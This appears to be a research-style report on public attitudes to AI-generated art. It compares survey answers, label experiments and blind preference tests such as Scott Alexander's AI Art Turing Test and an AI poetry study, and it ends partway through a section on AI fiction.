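# Public attitudes to AI-generated art: stated dislike, blind preference, and anger over jobs and tech wealth

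## What AI-generated art is and how attitudes to it are measured

AI-generated art means pictures, texts and music made mainly by a generative model, a computer program that is trained on a very large number of existing works and produces new ones on a person's instructions. Image generators such as DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion need only a typed sentence from the user, and by 2022 their output had spread across social media and art forums. Many people dislike it. One complaint in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study that followed Chinese painters over several years, is that the pictures all look the same, "shallow, soulless". Yet when researchers hide which works are AI-generated, people often like them as much as the human ones, and sometimes more.

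The same person can prefer an AI-made picture and, minutes later, say they dislike AI art. In the autumn of 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander ran the quiz behind Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, in which more than 11,000 people looked at fifty pictures and guessed which ones were AI-generated. They then named a favourite and scored AI art from 1 to 5. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that 47% of the people who gave AI art the lowest score had an AI-made favourite, and that 80% of those with an AI-made favourite in this group believed a human had made it.

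### How an image generator works

Most objections to AI art concern how the pictures are made. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes the process. An image generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the network produces nonsense. Developers show it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a very large number of times.

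Diffusion, one popular method, uses captioned pictures as training examples. Developers add random noise to each picture, like the snow on an old television, and train the network to predict the noise they added. Subtracting that noise gives the picture back. The trained network can then start from pure noise and a new caption and remove the noise it predicts, step by step, until it produces a new picture.

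The company behind Stable Diffusion told the Copyright Office that it had trained its model on two billion pairs of images and captions. Many artists object that developers used their work in this way without asking or paying. This objection concerns the developers' choice of training data, because a diffusion model can also be trained on openly licensed images. Researchers at Cornell trained a generator called CommonCanvas on roughly 70 million images whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, and reported results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% of the data.

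Using a trained generator is quick. The user types a prompt, looks at the result, then rewords the prompt and tries again. A prompt may be as short as "cartoon spaceship" or may describe subject, style and technique at length. The same prompt usually gives a different picture each time, but Midjourney users can get nearly the same picture twice by entering a number, called the seed, that fixes the starting noise (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, 2025).

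A user who generates an image from a prompt decides only part of what it shows. The US Copyright Office tried a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details in the image that the prompt did not specify: the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, clothes under the robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that, with current tools, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control to count as the author.

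It also described a range that is useful outside copyright law, from an artist who uses AI as a tool and remains the author to a machine that generates everything, with many mixtures in between. In this report, "AI-generated art" means works made mostly by a model, so it excludes the work of a painter who uses software to clean up a background. Even a fully generated picture usually has a person behind it who wrote the prompt and picked one result, which affects how to read the tests below.

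### Three ways to measure an attitude

The simplest way to measure attitudes to AI-generated art is to ask people. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, told respondents to imagine a painting they really liked, then asked whether they would like it more, less or the same if they learned that AI had made it. Pew found that 49% of Americans said less and 48% said their view would not change. Respondents in such a survey don't see a painting, so they can only answer from their opinion of AI painting in general and a guess about how they would react. Their answers are stated attitudes, meaning what people say about AI art as a category.

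The wording of the question matters. Alexander asked for opinions "on a purely artistic level", so that people who thought the generators plagiarised artists could set that aside. Pew's question has no such restriction, so people may answer "less" because they think poorly of the pictures, sympathise with painters or dislike technology companies. Chen and colleagues concede that even Alexander's wording did not separate views about quality from a preference for human makers or from ethical concerns.

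In a blind test, people judge works without being told who or what made them. The natural thing to count is how often they choose the AI works, but that count means little until one knows how many AI works there were to choose from. Hence the subtraction:

Blind preference = AI works' share of the choices − AI works' share of the set

In an invented example, a gallery hangs 40 pictures, 16 of them (40%) AI-made, and 90 of its 200 visitors (45%) name an AI picture as their favourite. Blind preference is the AI share of favourites minus the AI share of pictures, so here it is 45 − 40 = +5 percentage points, a slight lean towards AI, even though most visitors chose a human work. If 24 of the 40 pictures had been AI-made, the same 90 votes would give 45 − 60 = −15 points, a clear lean towards human work. Zero means that people chose as if the source made no difference.

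In a blind test, viewers are not told whether a person or an AI made a work, but they still form a belief about it. This belief, called perceived authorship, may affect how much they like the work.

The third method deals with this by controlling what people believe. In a label experiment the researchers show the same picture to different people, telling some that a human made it and others that AI did. The picture is the same, so a difference in the ratings must come from the label:

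Label effect = mean rating under a human label − mean rating under an AI label

In another invented example, four people see a landscape labeled as human-made and rate it 6, 5, 5 and 4 out of 7, a mean of 5. Four others see the same landscape labeled as AI-generated and rate it 5, 5, 4 and 4, a mean of 4.5. The label effect is the first mean minus the second, or 0.5 points, so a positive number means that the AI label lowers the rating.

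*Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels using only AI-made paintings that volunteers in a pretest could not reliably tell from human work. In the first study, 65 people saw the paintings in pairs, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made, and the researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants. The mean rating on a seven-point scale was 5.29 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label, a label effect of 0.42. The researchers acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably made the gap larger.

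The meaning of a measured label effect depends on which conditions a study compares and what it asks people to rate. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, point out that some experimenters compare an AI label with a human label, while others compare viewers who know the source with viewers who are told nothing. Viewers who are told nothing may or may not assume a human artist, so the two designs need not give the same figure. In Horton and colleagues' *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), 119 people rated 28 images, half of them, chosen at random, under an AI label. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points averaged over all the qualities in the questionnaire, but by 0.45 points on how expensive the image seemed. The label effect therefore varies with the quality being rated, and a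 study that asks about price will tend to find a bigger effect than one that asks about colour.

### Why the three can disagree

Surveys measure people's opinions of AI-generated art as a category, blind tests measure their reactions to a single work, and label experiments measure their reactions to a work together with its stated origin. The same person can honestly respond differently to each.

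Survey answers about AI art mostly reflect opinions of ordinary AI pictures, while blind tests that screen their images measure reactions to good ones. A viewer who thinks nine in ten AI pictures are rubbish will give AI art a low score but may still choose the tenth in a blind test, and test organisers tend to show pictures like the tenth. Alexander discarded submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoided the familiar DALL-E "house style". He says the people who loathe AI art may be tired of wading through exactly the pictures he left out. Wang and colleagues screened their paintings even more strictly. Both had good reasons, since an obvious sixth finger would reveal that a picture was AI-generated.

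The effect of a picture's history is harder to isolate, as an episode from May 2026 illustrates. An anonymous artist posted a detail of a real Monet water lily painting from around 1915 on the social network X, labelled it as AI-made, and asked people to explain what made it inferior to a real Monet. *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commenters found the composition incoherent and the greens muddled, and that one wrote more than 700 words on its failings. This is weak evidence because the post had already told people that the picture was inferior and asked only for the reasons, no second group saw it under Monet's name, and some people were not fooled. The oil painter Kendric Tonn, for example, called it "a very credible Monet". The episode does show that people can judge a picture and a story about it at the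 same time without noticing that these are separate judgments.

Different measures of attitudes to AI art can give conflicting results even within one study. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) asked 201 people to rate 40 images, half of them AI-made, and to say how likely each was to be the work of AI. On average, participants liked the AI images more, but they gave lower ratings to the images they believed were AI-made. Both results are possible because participants could not reliably tell the two kinds apart, so many human-made images were also rated lower for looking like AI.

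### Five explanations of the opposition

People may object to AI-generated pictures even when they like them. Five main reasons could explain this, and they differ in what would have to change for the opposition to go away.

The first objection is that AI art is bad, or bad in ways only a trained eye can see. A digital artist who goes by Ilzo told Astral Codex Ten that the details in a real picture have a logic, while in an AI-made picture of a ruined gateway the ornaments resemble nothing in particular and the arches trail off. If poor quality is what bothers people, at least experts should dislike AI art in blind tests, and the opposition should shrink as the generators improve.

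Better pictures would not change the minds of people who object to AI art because of its maker. Bianchi and colleagues review research in which people value a painting more when they learn about the skill, time and intention that went into it, and AI seems to offer little of any of these. In one experiment they describe, participants rated work they thought a human had made with little effort as more creative than work they thought AI had made with a lot of effort. On this account, people should like a picture less when it is labelled as AI-made, even if they would otherwise like it.

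A third possibility is moral conviction, as some people may believe that making art this way is wrong whatever its consequences. Their opposition is "consequence-insensitive" if they would keep it even if the technology turned out to be safe and beneficial. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a pair of studies covering several uses of AI, most participants were not opposed, but most of the opponents said that proof of benefit would not change their minds. Moral judgement can also change separately from aesthetic judgement. Psychologists writing in Scientific American report that learning how AI art is made changed people's moral view of the images but not how attractive they found them.

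The fourth is labour displacement, the loss of work or pay because a machine, or cheaper workers elsewhere, can do the task. An objection on these grounds should weaken if illustrators kept their income or received a share of the revenue from AI generators. It should be strongest among people who draw for a living or know someone who does.

The last possible reason for disliking AI art is anger at the people who own the technology. Wang and colleagues count the concentration of power over cultural production among the legitimate reasons for resisting AI art, along with lost jobs and training without consent. Someone with this objection might accept an AI-generated picture if it came from a public or non-profit model. This opposition should correlate more strongly with people's opinions of technology companies and billionaires than with their opinions of art.

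In practice these objections overlap. A painter in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* said of AI that borrows from their drawings without asking, "it's not just unfair—it's stealing my future opportunities". This objection is both moral and economic, but a survey with a single "negative" option would record neither reason. A blind test can isolate quality, and a label experiment can isolate the effect of being told about the maker, but it can't show why the maker matters. To separate the other three, researchers have to change the facts, or ask people to imagine them changed, and see who still objects.

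## What people say about AI-generated art in surveys

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 49% of US adults would think less of a painting they liked if they learned that AI had made it, while 48% would not change their view, effectively a tie. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. Its sample is one of the strongest of any poll on AI-generated art because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, whereas many pollsters rely on volunteers who sign up online.

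Pew also asked the same people about six other cases. A song they liked drew the fewest negative answers, fewer than the painting. If they learned that AI had created the song, 38% would like it less and 58% would not change their view. By comparison, 41% would react negatively to finding out that a customer service agent was a chatbot. People were much more negative about politics and journalism. If a candidate had used AI to help write a speech they liked, 71% would like the candidate less, and 56% would think less of a news article that had informed them. Readers rely on a speech or an article to learn what someone believes or what happened, so its source affects whether they can trust it. They don't rely on a painting in this way, which may be why fewer people mind, but Pew did not ask for reasons.

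In the painting question, the respondent already likes the picture and only its maker changes, so taken literally, the question isn't about quality. On that reading, the 49% are people who care who made a picture, however good it looks, though some probably answered based on a low opinion of AI images in general.

Younger adults object most. Among people under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% would like the song less, compared with 36% and 26% of those aged 65 and over. Unfamiliarity with AI can't explain this, since 62% of under-30s in the same survey had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of the oldest group (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Answers also differ by race, with 54% of White adults saying they would like the painting less, compared with 49% of Asian, 40% of Hispanic and 34% of Black adults.

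In the same survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16% expected it to make them better. But when Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 what chatbots do for them personally, more thought chatbots helped their own creativity than thought chatbots hurt it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026). Adults under 30 were evenly split, according to Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026).

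In a 2025 Pew survey, 76% of respondents said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

### Polls outside the United States

Europeans express a stronger preference for human work than Americans do, though they were asked a more general question. The European Commission's *Europeans’ attitudes towards culture* (2025) is based on interviews with 26,319 people in all 27 EU countries between 18 February and 16 March 2025. Overall, 81% preferred human-made content to AI-generated content, with national figures ranging from 75% in Romania and 76% in Italy to 94% in Sweden. This does not show that Europeans are more hostile than Americans, because someone can prefer human-made content in general and still not care who made a particular painting. The Commission's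 summary, *Eurobarometer publishes findings on Europeans’ attitudes towards culture* (2025), also reports that 48% thought they could tell an AI artwork from a human one and that 73% were concerned about artists' jobs or earnings.

In a Russian poll from November 2026, 59% of respondents also opposed the use of AI in art, and 93% wanted labels on works that people create with it, according to Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026). The music service KION Music and the media project Hi-Tech Mail conducted the poll, according to CNews' *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026). "The use of AI in art" could mean anything from cleaning up a recording to generating a whole song, so the 59% is hard to compare with figures from elsewhere.

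Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 for the music streaming company Deezer (2025), in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and four European countries, between 6 and 10 October 2025. It found that 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 52% wanted such songs kept out of the main charts. Two features of the poll may have pushed answers in that direction. Deezer promotes itself as the platform that detects and tags AI music. Respondents also had to pick out the AI-generated tracks among three recordings before answering, and 97% failed. More than half said this made them uncomfortable, and failing the test probably made people more likely to want labels.

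### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about AI music in many ways, and the share of unfavourable answers ranges from 38% to 62%. Besides Pew and Deezer, three firms have published comparable figures for the United States. *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), from the entertainment data company Luminate, reports a survey the company ran in September 2025. The consulting firm Bain included a question on the subject in its 2025 survey of media habits, and Angus Reid Forum USA polled 1,007 adults.

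| Poll | What people had to consider | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | A song they like, which they later learn AI created | 38% would like it less |
| Deezer | Coming across a fully AI-generated track | 40% of streaming users would skip it |
| Luminate | Music made with the help of generative AI | 44% would be less interested |
| Angus Reid Forum USA | Musicians using AI in their work | 55% would prefer them not to |
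| Bain | Music that AI generated wholly or in part | 62% would be less likely to engage with it, or would not engage at all |

The highest and lowest figures come from very different questions, though wording can't explain the whole spread because the samples also differ. Pew asked about a song people already like, so changing their minds means giving something up. Bain asked about music people haven't heard yet, so they lose nothing by rejecting it. Bain also combined those who would refuse to listen with those who were only less likely to.

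Comparisons within one survey are more reliable because the same people answer both questions. In the Deezer poll, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. Those shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers. Presumably they were thinking of choosing to try an AI song in one case and having one turn up in a playlist in the other.

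Attitudes depend more on whether AI helps a person or replaces one. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports a 2026 survey with Bentley University in which three in four adults accepted businesses using AI for brainstorming or early drafts, provided they disclosed it, and 53% accepted AI producing the final text, images or video. But 62% objected to AI-generated people or voices, even with disclosure. Asked what they thought in general of businesses creating advertisements with AI, 49% were negative and 19% positive. Since 49% and 75% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have disliked AI advertising in general but accepted AI for drafts.

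A small survey about people's favourite works found a similar divide. For the Scientific American article *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US residents to name a favourite work of art in any medium, then imagine learning that AI had created it with no human involvement. About 62% would like it less, 32% would feel the same and nearly 5% would like it more. That is more negative than Pew's result, as one would expect when the work is a favourite and the question rules out any human contribution. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way on the 62%.

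Béchard and Kreiman also asked whether people who use AI to make art are artists. The largest group, 42%, said yes, but only if the person gives the AI significant guidance. Another 13% said yes outright, 31% said no and 13% were unsure. If the only options had been "yes" and "no", the result would have depended on whether the largest group pictured a user who gives significant guidance.

Attitudes to AI in film are similarly mixed. In a poll by TheWrap, a Hollywood trade publication, and the National Research Group, 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were. Almost three in five found it unacceptable for a studio to release a film whose script AI had written from scratch. Yet when asked how the use of AI would affect their interest in different kinds of content, the largest group in every case said it would make no difference.

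Attitudes also depend on the kind of work, but polls disagree about which kinds people most want humans to make. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* found that roughly 75% of Americans wanted a person to make their news and entertainment, and about two-thirds wanted the same for art and marketing. Béchard and Kreiman's respondents were also more willing to accept AI in digital art than in podcasts, television or films. But Pew found more resistance to an AI painting than to an AI song. The wording may partly explain the difference, since "painting" suggests a person with a brush, while "digital art" suggests someone already using software.

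One survey result conflicts with nearly all the others. EMARKETER's *Humans still win the content race* reports an April 2025 survey in which 57.3% of millennials and 49.5% of Generation Z said knowing AI had created an advertisement made them like it more. Gallup found a year later that 66% of adults under 30 viewed AI in advertising negatively. Opinion may have become more negative between the two surveys. But the EMARKETER result looks like the outlier, because Pew's figures for young adults were already strongly negative in June 2025.

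### Young people and the trend over time

Luminate's surveys complicate the finding that young people object most. Luminate measures net interest, the share of people who would be more interested in something if AI had helped to make it, minus the share who would be less interested. Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are 'more wary than willing' to engage with AI* (2026) describes results that Luminate published in July 2026. In every medium, people aged 55 and over were the most negative group and those aged 13 to 17 had positive net interest. For films and television with AI-written scripts, 18- to 24-year-olds scored 58 points lower than 13- to 17-year-olds.

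The results for teenagers don't contradict Pew's, because Pew surveyed only adults. The results for older people seem to, but Luminate asked people in advance how interested they would be, while Pew asked about something they already liked. A seventy-year-old may not want to seek out an AI film and also see no reason to stop liking a picture because AI made it.

Opinion has probably become somewhat more negative. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Luminate's net interest score for AI in music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% that autumn. Stenziano wrote in *What creators and marketers should know about mixed attitudes on AI art*, published in Ipsos's *What the Future*, that people had become more sensitive about AI in film, music and literature over the previous year. But the results of Ipsos's tracking poll on who should create content changed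 little over a couple of years. Perhaps most people settled early on a preference for human work and have since come to feel more strongly about AI work.

### How art compares with AI in general

Americans are about as negative about AI in art as they are about AI in general, or slightly less so. The most direct comparison is YouGov (2025), which asked 1,128 US citizens in August 2025 whether AI's impact on various areas had been positive or negative so far. For creative culture, which included fashion, art, music, film and games, 32% said positive and 42% negative. Responses were much more favorable for healthcare (43% positive, 23% negative) and less favorable for the youngest generations (26% positive, 45% negative).

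In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 31% expected AI to have positive effects on society as a whole and 46% expected negative ones. Pew's February 2026 survey was more negative, with 16% positive and 40% negative, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The balance for society in 2026 was therefore −15 points in the YouGov poll and −24 in Pew's, compared with −10 for creative culture in 2025. These polls used different questions at different times, so the gap may not be real, but nothing in them suggests that art provokes unusual hostility.

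People rate AI's creative abilities lower than its other abilities. In July 2026, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at answering questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% thought it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% thought AI was better and 37% thought it was worse.

In spring 2026, YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with professionals in several creative fields, and AI was rated most favorably in visual art. There, 22% thought AI was better, 19% about equal and 43% worse. The share answering "worse" was 46% for composing music and for writing TV scripts, and 51% for novels. When respondents predicted how AI would compare in ten years, "worse" fell only to 37% for visual art and "better" rose only to 24%. So many of those who think AI pictures are inferior do not expect better generators to change that, which makes sense if some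 of them consider the pictures worse because no person made them.

### What a hypothetical question can predict

In answering Pew's question and most of the others, people predict their own reactions. Their answers should be a reasonable guide to decisions they make knowing that AI is involved, such as whether to support a labelling rule or buy a ticket to a film advertised as AI-made. The answers also show which groups are likely to object and which uses will meet the most opposition.

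These survey answers don't show how strongly people will react. Suppose 100 people rate a painting out of 7, and 49 of them lower their rating when they learn that AI made it. If each takes off one point, the mean falls by 0.49. If each takes off three points, it falls by 1.47. The result of Pew's question would be 49% in both cases. Wang and colleagues' label effect of 0.42 points is close to the smaller figure. It could mean that about half of people mind a little, or that a few people mind a great deal.

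People's predictions of their own behavior also can't show what they will do when nobody tells them a work is AI-generated, and the surveys suggest that this is common. In the Deezer poll, 58% of streaming users believed their platform had never recommended them fully AI-generated music, and another 25% were not sure.

Listening figures don't settle whether the public avoids AI music either. Fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of daily uploads to Deezer in late 2025 but only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer removes these tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeps them off its editorial playlists, so most listeners never had the chance to accept or refuse them. Deezer also says that as many as 70% of the streams they did get were fraudulent.

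## What people choose when the source is hidden

The best-known blind test of AI art is the AI Art Turing Test, Scott Alexander's quiz from autumn 2024. It is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's.

### How Alexander set up the test

Alexander first planned 40 pictures, with five human and five AI-made works in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. According to Astral Codex Ten, readers sent in more good AI pictures than he expected, so he increased the set to 50, with 24 human and 26 AI-made works. The human art ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to works by Gauguin, Basquiat and living digital illustrators.

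He excluded AI pictures with obvious faults and human works that were easy to recognize as human. The second rule excluded most pictures with readable text, pop art, and tangled poses such as wrestlers, which the generators of the time got wrong. He also cropped some pictures of both kinds into odd shapes so that viewers couldn't identify AI pictures by a generator's default proportions. Viewers mostly had to rely on style and workmanship.

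The instructions, which a test-taker reproduced on the blog Coagulopath, warned people that the split between human and AI pictures might not be exactly even and asked them not to zoom in or use any tools. People answered "human" or "AI" for each of the 50 pictures. Afterwards they named the picture they were most sure a human had made, the one they were most sure AI had made, and their favourite. Their guesses may therefore have influenced which picture they chose as their favourite.

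### Who could tell the difference

The median score was 60%, or 30 of 50 pictures, where guessing would give 25. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people judged AI-made pictures to be human work 42% of the time and human-made pictures to be human work 63% of the time.

Many mistakes came from judging by style. Alexander had warned people not to assume that an oil painting meant a human and a digital look meant AI, but they did anyway. He estimated that if each style had included equal numbers of human and AI pictures, people would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century works human and only 31% of the digital ones. An AI-made Paris street scene was judged human by 84% of people, compared with 49% for a village scene by Gauguin. The human-made picture that fooled the most people was Mitchell Stuart's digital painting of a giant ship, which only 16% thought was made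 by a human.

Artists did only slightly better. Professional artists averaged 66%, people who hated AI art 64%, and professional artists who hated AI art 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right.

Ilzo, the digital artist who criticised the ruined gateway, is a friend of Alexander's who tried an early version of the test. Ilzo also noticed that the gateway's ornamental disks, which ought to match, differ in size and colour, and that one column has a doorway that its twin lacks. Ilzo said that human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague so that it doesn't draw attention.

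The Coagulopath blogger, who scored 88%, looked for the same kind of fault. In one AI-made picture of a riverside café, some of the chairs and tables sit inside one another and plants grow inside the window frames. Faults that ruin a picture for an artist evidently don't ruin it for everyone, since the café was the most popular picture in the test. The gateway was the least convincing picture in the set, and only 9% of people thought a human had made it, yet 327 people named it their favourite.

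### Which pictures people liked best

Six of the top ten pictures were AI-made, including the two most popular, the café with 642 votes and a leafy lane with 549. Most of the popular AI pictures looked Impressionist, and the only human Impressionist work in the set was the Gauguin, which drew 41 votes. To check whether a preference for Impressionism explained the result, Alexander removed every picture in that style. Human works then took the first two places, but an AI picture came third and four of the top ten were AI-made.

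Chen and colleagues counted the votes for all 50 pictures, because a top ten ignores votes for the other 40. AI works made up 55.6% of favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged, so the blind preference for AI was about 3.5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues list the votes for each picture, and Alexander names the makers. Together, these show where the AI lead came from.

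| Who made the pictures | Pictures | Votes as favourite | Votes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human artists | 24 | 4,068 | 170 |
| Jack Galler, with AI | 8 | 2,505 | 313 |
| Ryan Wise, with AI | 9 | 735 | 82 |
| Other or uncredited people, with AI | 9 | 1,864 | 207 |

Galler and Wise both read the blog. Galler's pictures, mostly landscapes and town scenes, averaged almost four times as many votes as Wise's. Without Galler's pictures and the votes for them, AI works make up 43% of the set and get 39% of the votes, a four-point lean towards human art. This recount is rough, because people who voted for Galler's pictures would have had to choose something else, perhaps another AI picture. But it suggests that the AI lead depended heavily on one person's sense of what people like.

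### What the test cannot show

The 95% interval around the 3.5 points, from 2.4 to 4.5, understates the uncertainty because it allows for different respondents but not for different pictures. The table shows that the results vary a lot from picture to picture, so another 50 might easily have put human work ahead.

The respondents were also readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and were probably more interested in AI than most people. Of the 11,123 who took part, 1,951 named no favourite. It isn't possible to tell from the public data whether anyone took the test twice.

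Asking people for a single favourite also reveals little about their opinion of the other 49 pictures. Someone who loved the café and disliked the 25 other AI pictures would count as one vote for AI art, the same as someone who enjoyed them all. The question favours pictures that a few people adore over pictures that most people mildly like.

Many critics replied that the test makes AI look better than it is. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, complained that Alexander seemed to have chosen images to make the task hard and that many came from experienced users of the generators. It pointed to another online test in which people scored close to 100% when shown human and AI pictures of the same style side by side.

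Alexander concedes the point about his screening, but his test can still show that AI is able to produce pictures people like as much as admired human work. He chose the human works just as carefully, many of them because their reputations had lasted, so they are not typical of human pictures online either. A fair comparison of ordinary AI pictures with ordinary human ones would need random samples of both.

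### Matched pairs of paintings

Psychologists in Sydney avoided several of these problems by comparing similar pictures. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) paired each of 50 lesser-known works by famous painters, from the Baroque to Post-Impressionism, with a picture in a similar style from DALL-E 2, a generator that OpenAI released in 2022. One group of 127 students picked the picture they liked more from each pair. The researchers did not tell them that AI was involved, and mixed in 50 random pairs to hide the study's purpose. A separate group of 137 students knew that each pair contained one AI picture and had to find it.

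The first group preferred the AI pictures, with an effect size of 0.48, meaning the average student's share of AI choices was about half a standard deviation above 50%. If the students' shares follow a bell curve, about two in three students chose AI pictures more than half the time. The second group identified the AI pictures slightly better than chance, with an effect size of 0.31.

The AI pictures that the first group liked most also tended to be the ones that the second group found easiest to identify as AI, with a correlation of 0.42, so their appeal did not depend on being mistaken for human work. Controlling for brightness, contrast and visual complexity left the correlation unchanged, so some other feature made the pictures both attractive and recognisable. The researchers suggest that DALL-E 2 learned from images that were already popular.

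The students' own ratings of their interest in art, knowledge of art history and artistic personality made no significant difference to either result. But the ratings came from three quick questions to undergraduates, so they are weak evidence about trained artists.

The comparison still favoured AI in some ways. Van Hees and colleagues showed every picture as a square 200 pixels wide, which cropped the paintings and hid the texture of the paint. They left out famous paintings because students might have recognised them, and so probably excluded some of the most appealing ones. They also discarded AI images that didn't fit the painter's style.

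Other blind studies of pictures give mixed results. Grassini and Koivisto's participants liked the AI images more and reported more positive emotions on seeing them. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a small study with two AI and two human paintings, found almost no difference. Mean ratings on a five-point scale were 3.3 for the AI paintings and 3.2 for the human ones. The AI painting scored clearly higher in the first pair, 3.9 to 2.7, and the human painting scored higher in the second, 3.4 to 3.0. With so few pictures, the average mostly reflects which ones the researchers happened to include.

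### Poems from an old chatbot

The clearest preference for AI work is in poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model when the paper appeared, for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems for each poet rather than choosing the best.

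In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed whether a person or AI wrote each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, because they judged the imitations to be human work more often than they did the real poems.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as rhythm, beauty and originality. About a third were not told who wrote the poems. Asked how good each poem was, this group gave the AI poems a mean of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18. Across all participants, each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five human poems. The gap was largest for rhythm, and originality was the only quality with no significant difference. Before collecting the data, Porter and Machery had predicted that whether a poem was really by a human or an AI would not affect its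 ratings.

The choice of poems probably widened the gap. The five human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated five other poets. Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and a reader who struggles with Chaucer's fourteenth-century English may rate his poem lower for reasons unrelated to its quality.

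Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems, compared with 40% of the human ones.

### Does popular taste just favour kitsch?

In his newsletter, the journalist Max Read accepted the results of both the picture and the poetry tests but denied that they reflect well on AI art. He called the riverside café "art for a dentist's office". He argued that AI pictures are kitsch, meaning art that is comforting, easy and flattering, because their makers design the systems to please. The highest-rated poem in the poetry experiment was the imitation of Walt Whitman, which begins "I hear the call of nature, the rustling of the trees" and rhymes "trees"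 with "bees", though Whitman is famous for poems that don't rhyme. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the poems harshly in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

Read also objected that the test compares AI images with small digital copies of paintings. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, one of the human works, is roughly 12 by 16 feet and hangs in the Louvre. Test-takers saw it as a compressed thumbnail, and 60% thought AI had made it.

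The kitsch argument explains why AI wins blind votes, but a 2024 Marginal Revolution post about the poetry paper replied that pointing out people's poor taste does little to weaken the result. Alexander went further, suspecting that much contempt for AI art comes from a habit of looking down on whatever is new, cheap and easy for ordinary people to get.

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, sided with Read but tried to answer the charge of snobbery. He agreed that the art world has some empty status games and said that artists such as Warhol and Koons have made them their subject, but he thought corniness was a real fault too. Lantz sees art as a long project in which each work responds to earlier ones, so a picture separated from its history loses part of its meaning. People also sometimes decide that they want to like something difficult, learn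 how to look at it, and come to enjoy it, and a blind vote does not measure what they might learn to like.

Lantz gives a good reason not to judge quality by popularity alone, but the argument doesn't explain why the general public says it dislikes AI art. If most people enjoy kitsch, and AI art is kitsch, then only people with trained taste should object to the pictures themselves, and anyone else who dislikes AI art must have some other reason.

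### Newer models in fiction and music

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tests the claim about trained taste with a blind comparison of fiction. It collected 10,920 judgments of paired excerpts, one by a human writer and one by AI, from 516 college-educated readers and 28 readers with training from a Master of Fine Arts programme, the usual graduate degree for writers. The readers judged which excerpt was better written and which was closer to a particular author's style.

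When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. Their odds of choosing a human excerpt were six to eight times their odds of choosing an AI one. The general readers preferred the AI for writing quality, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, and had no significant preference on style.

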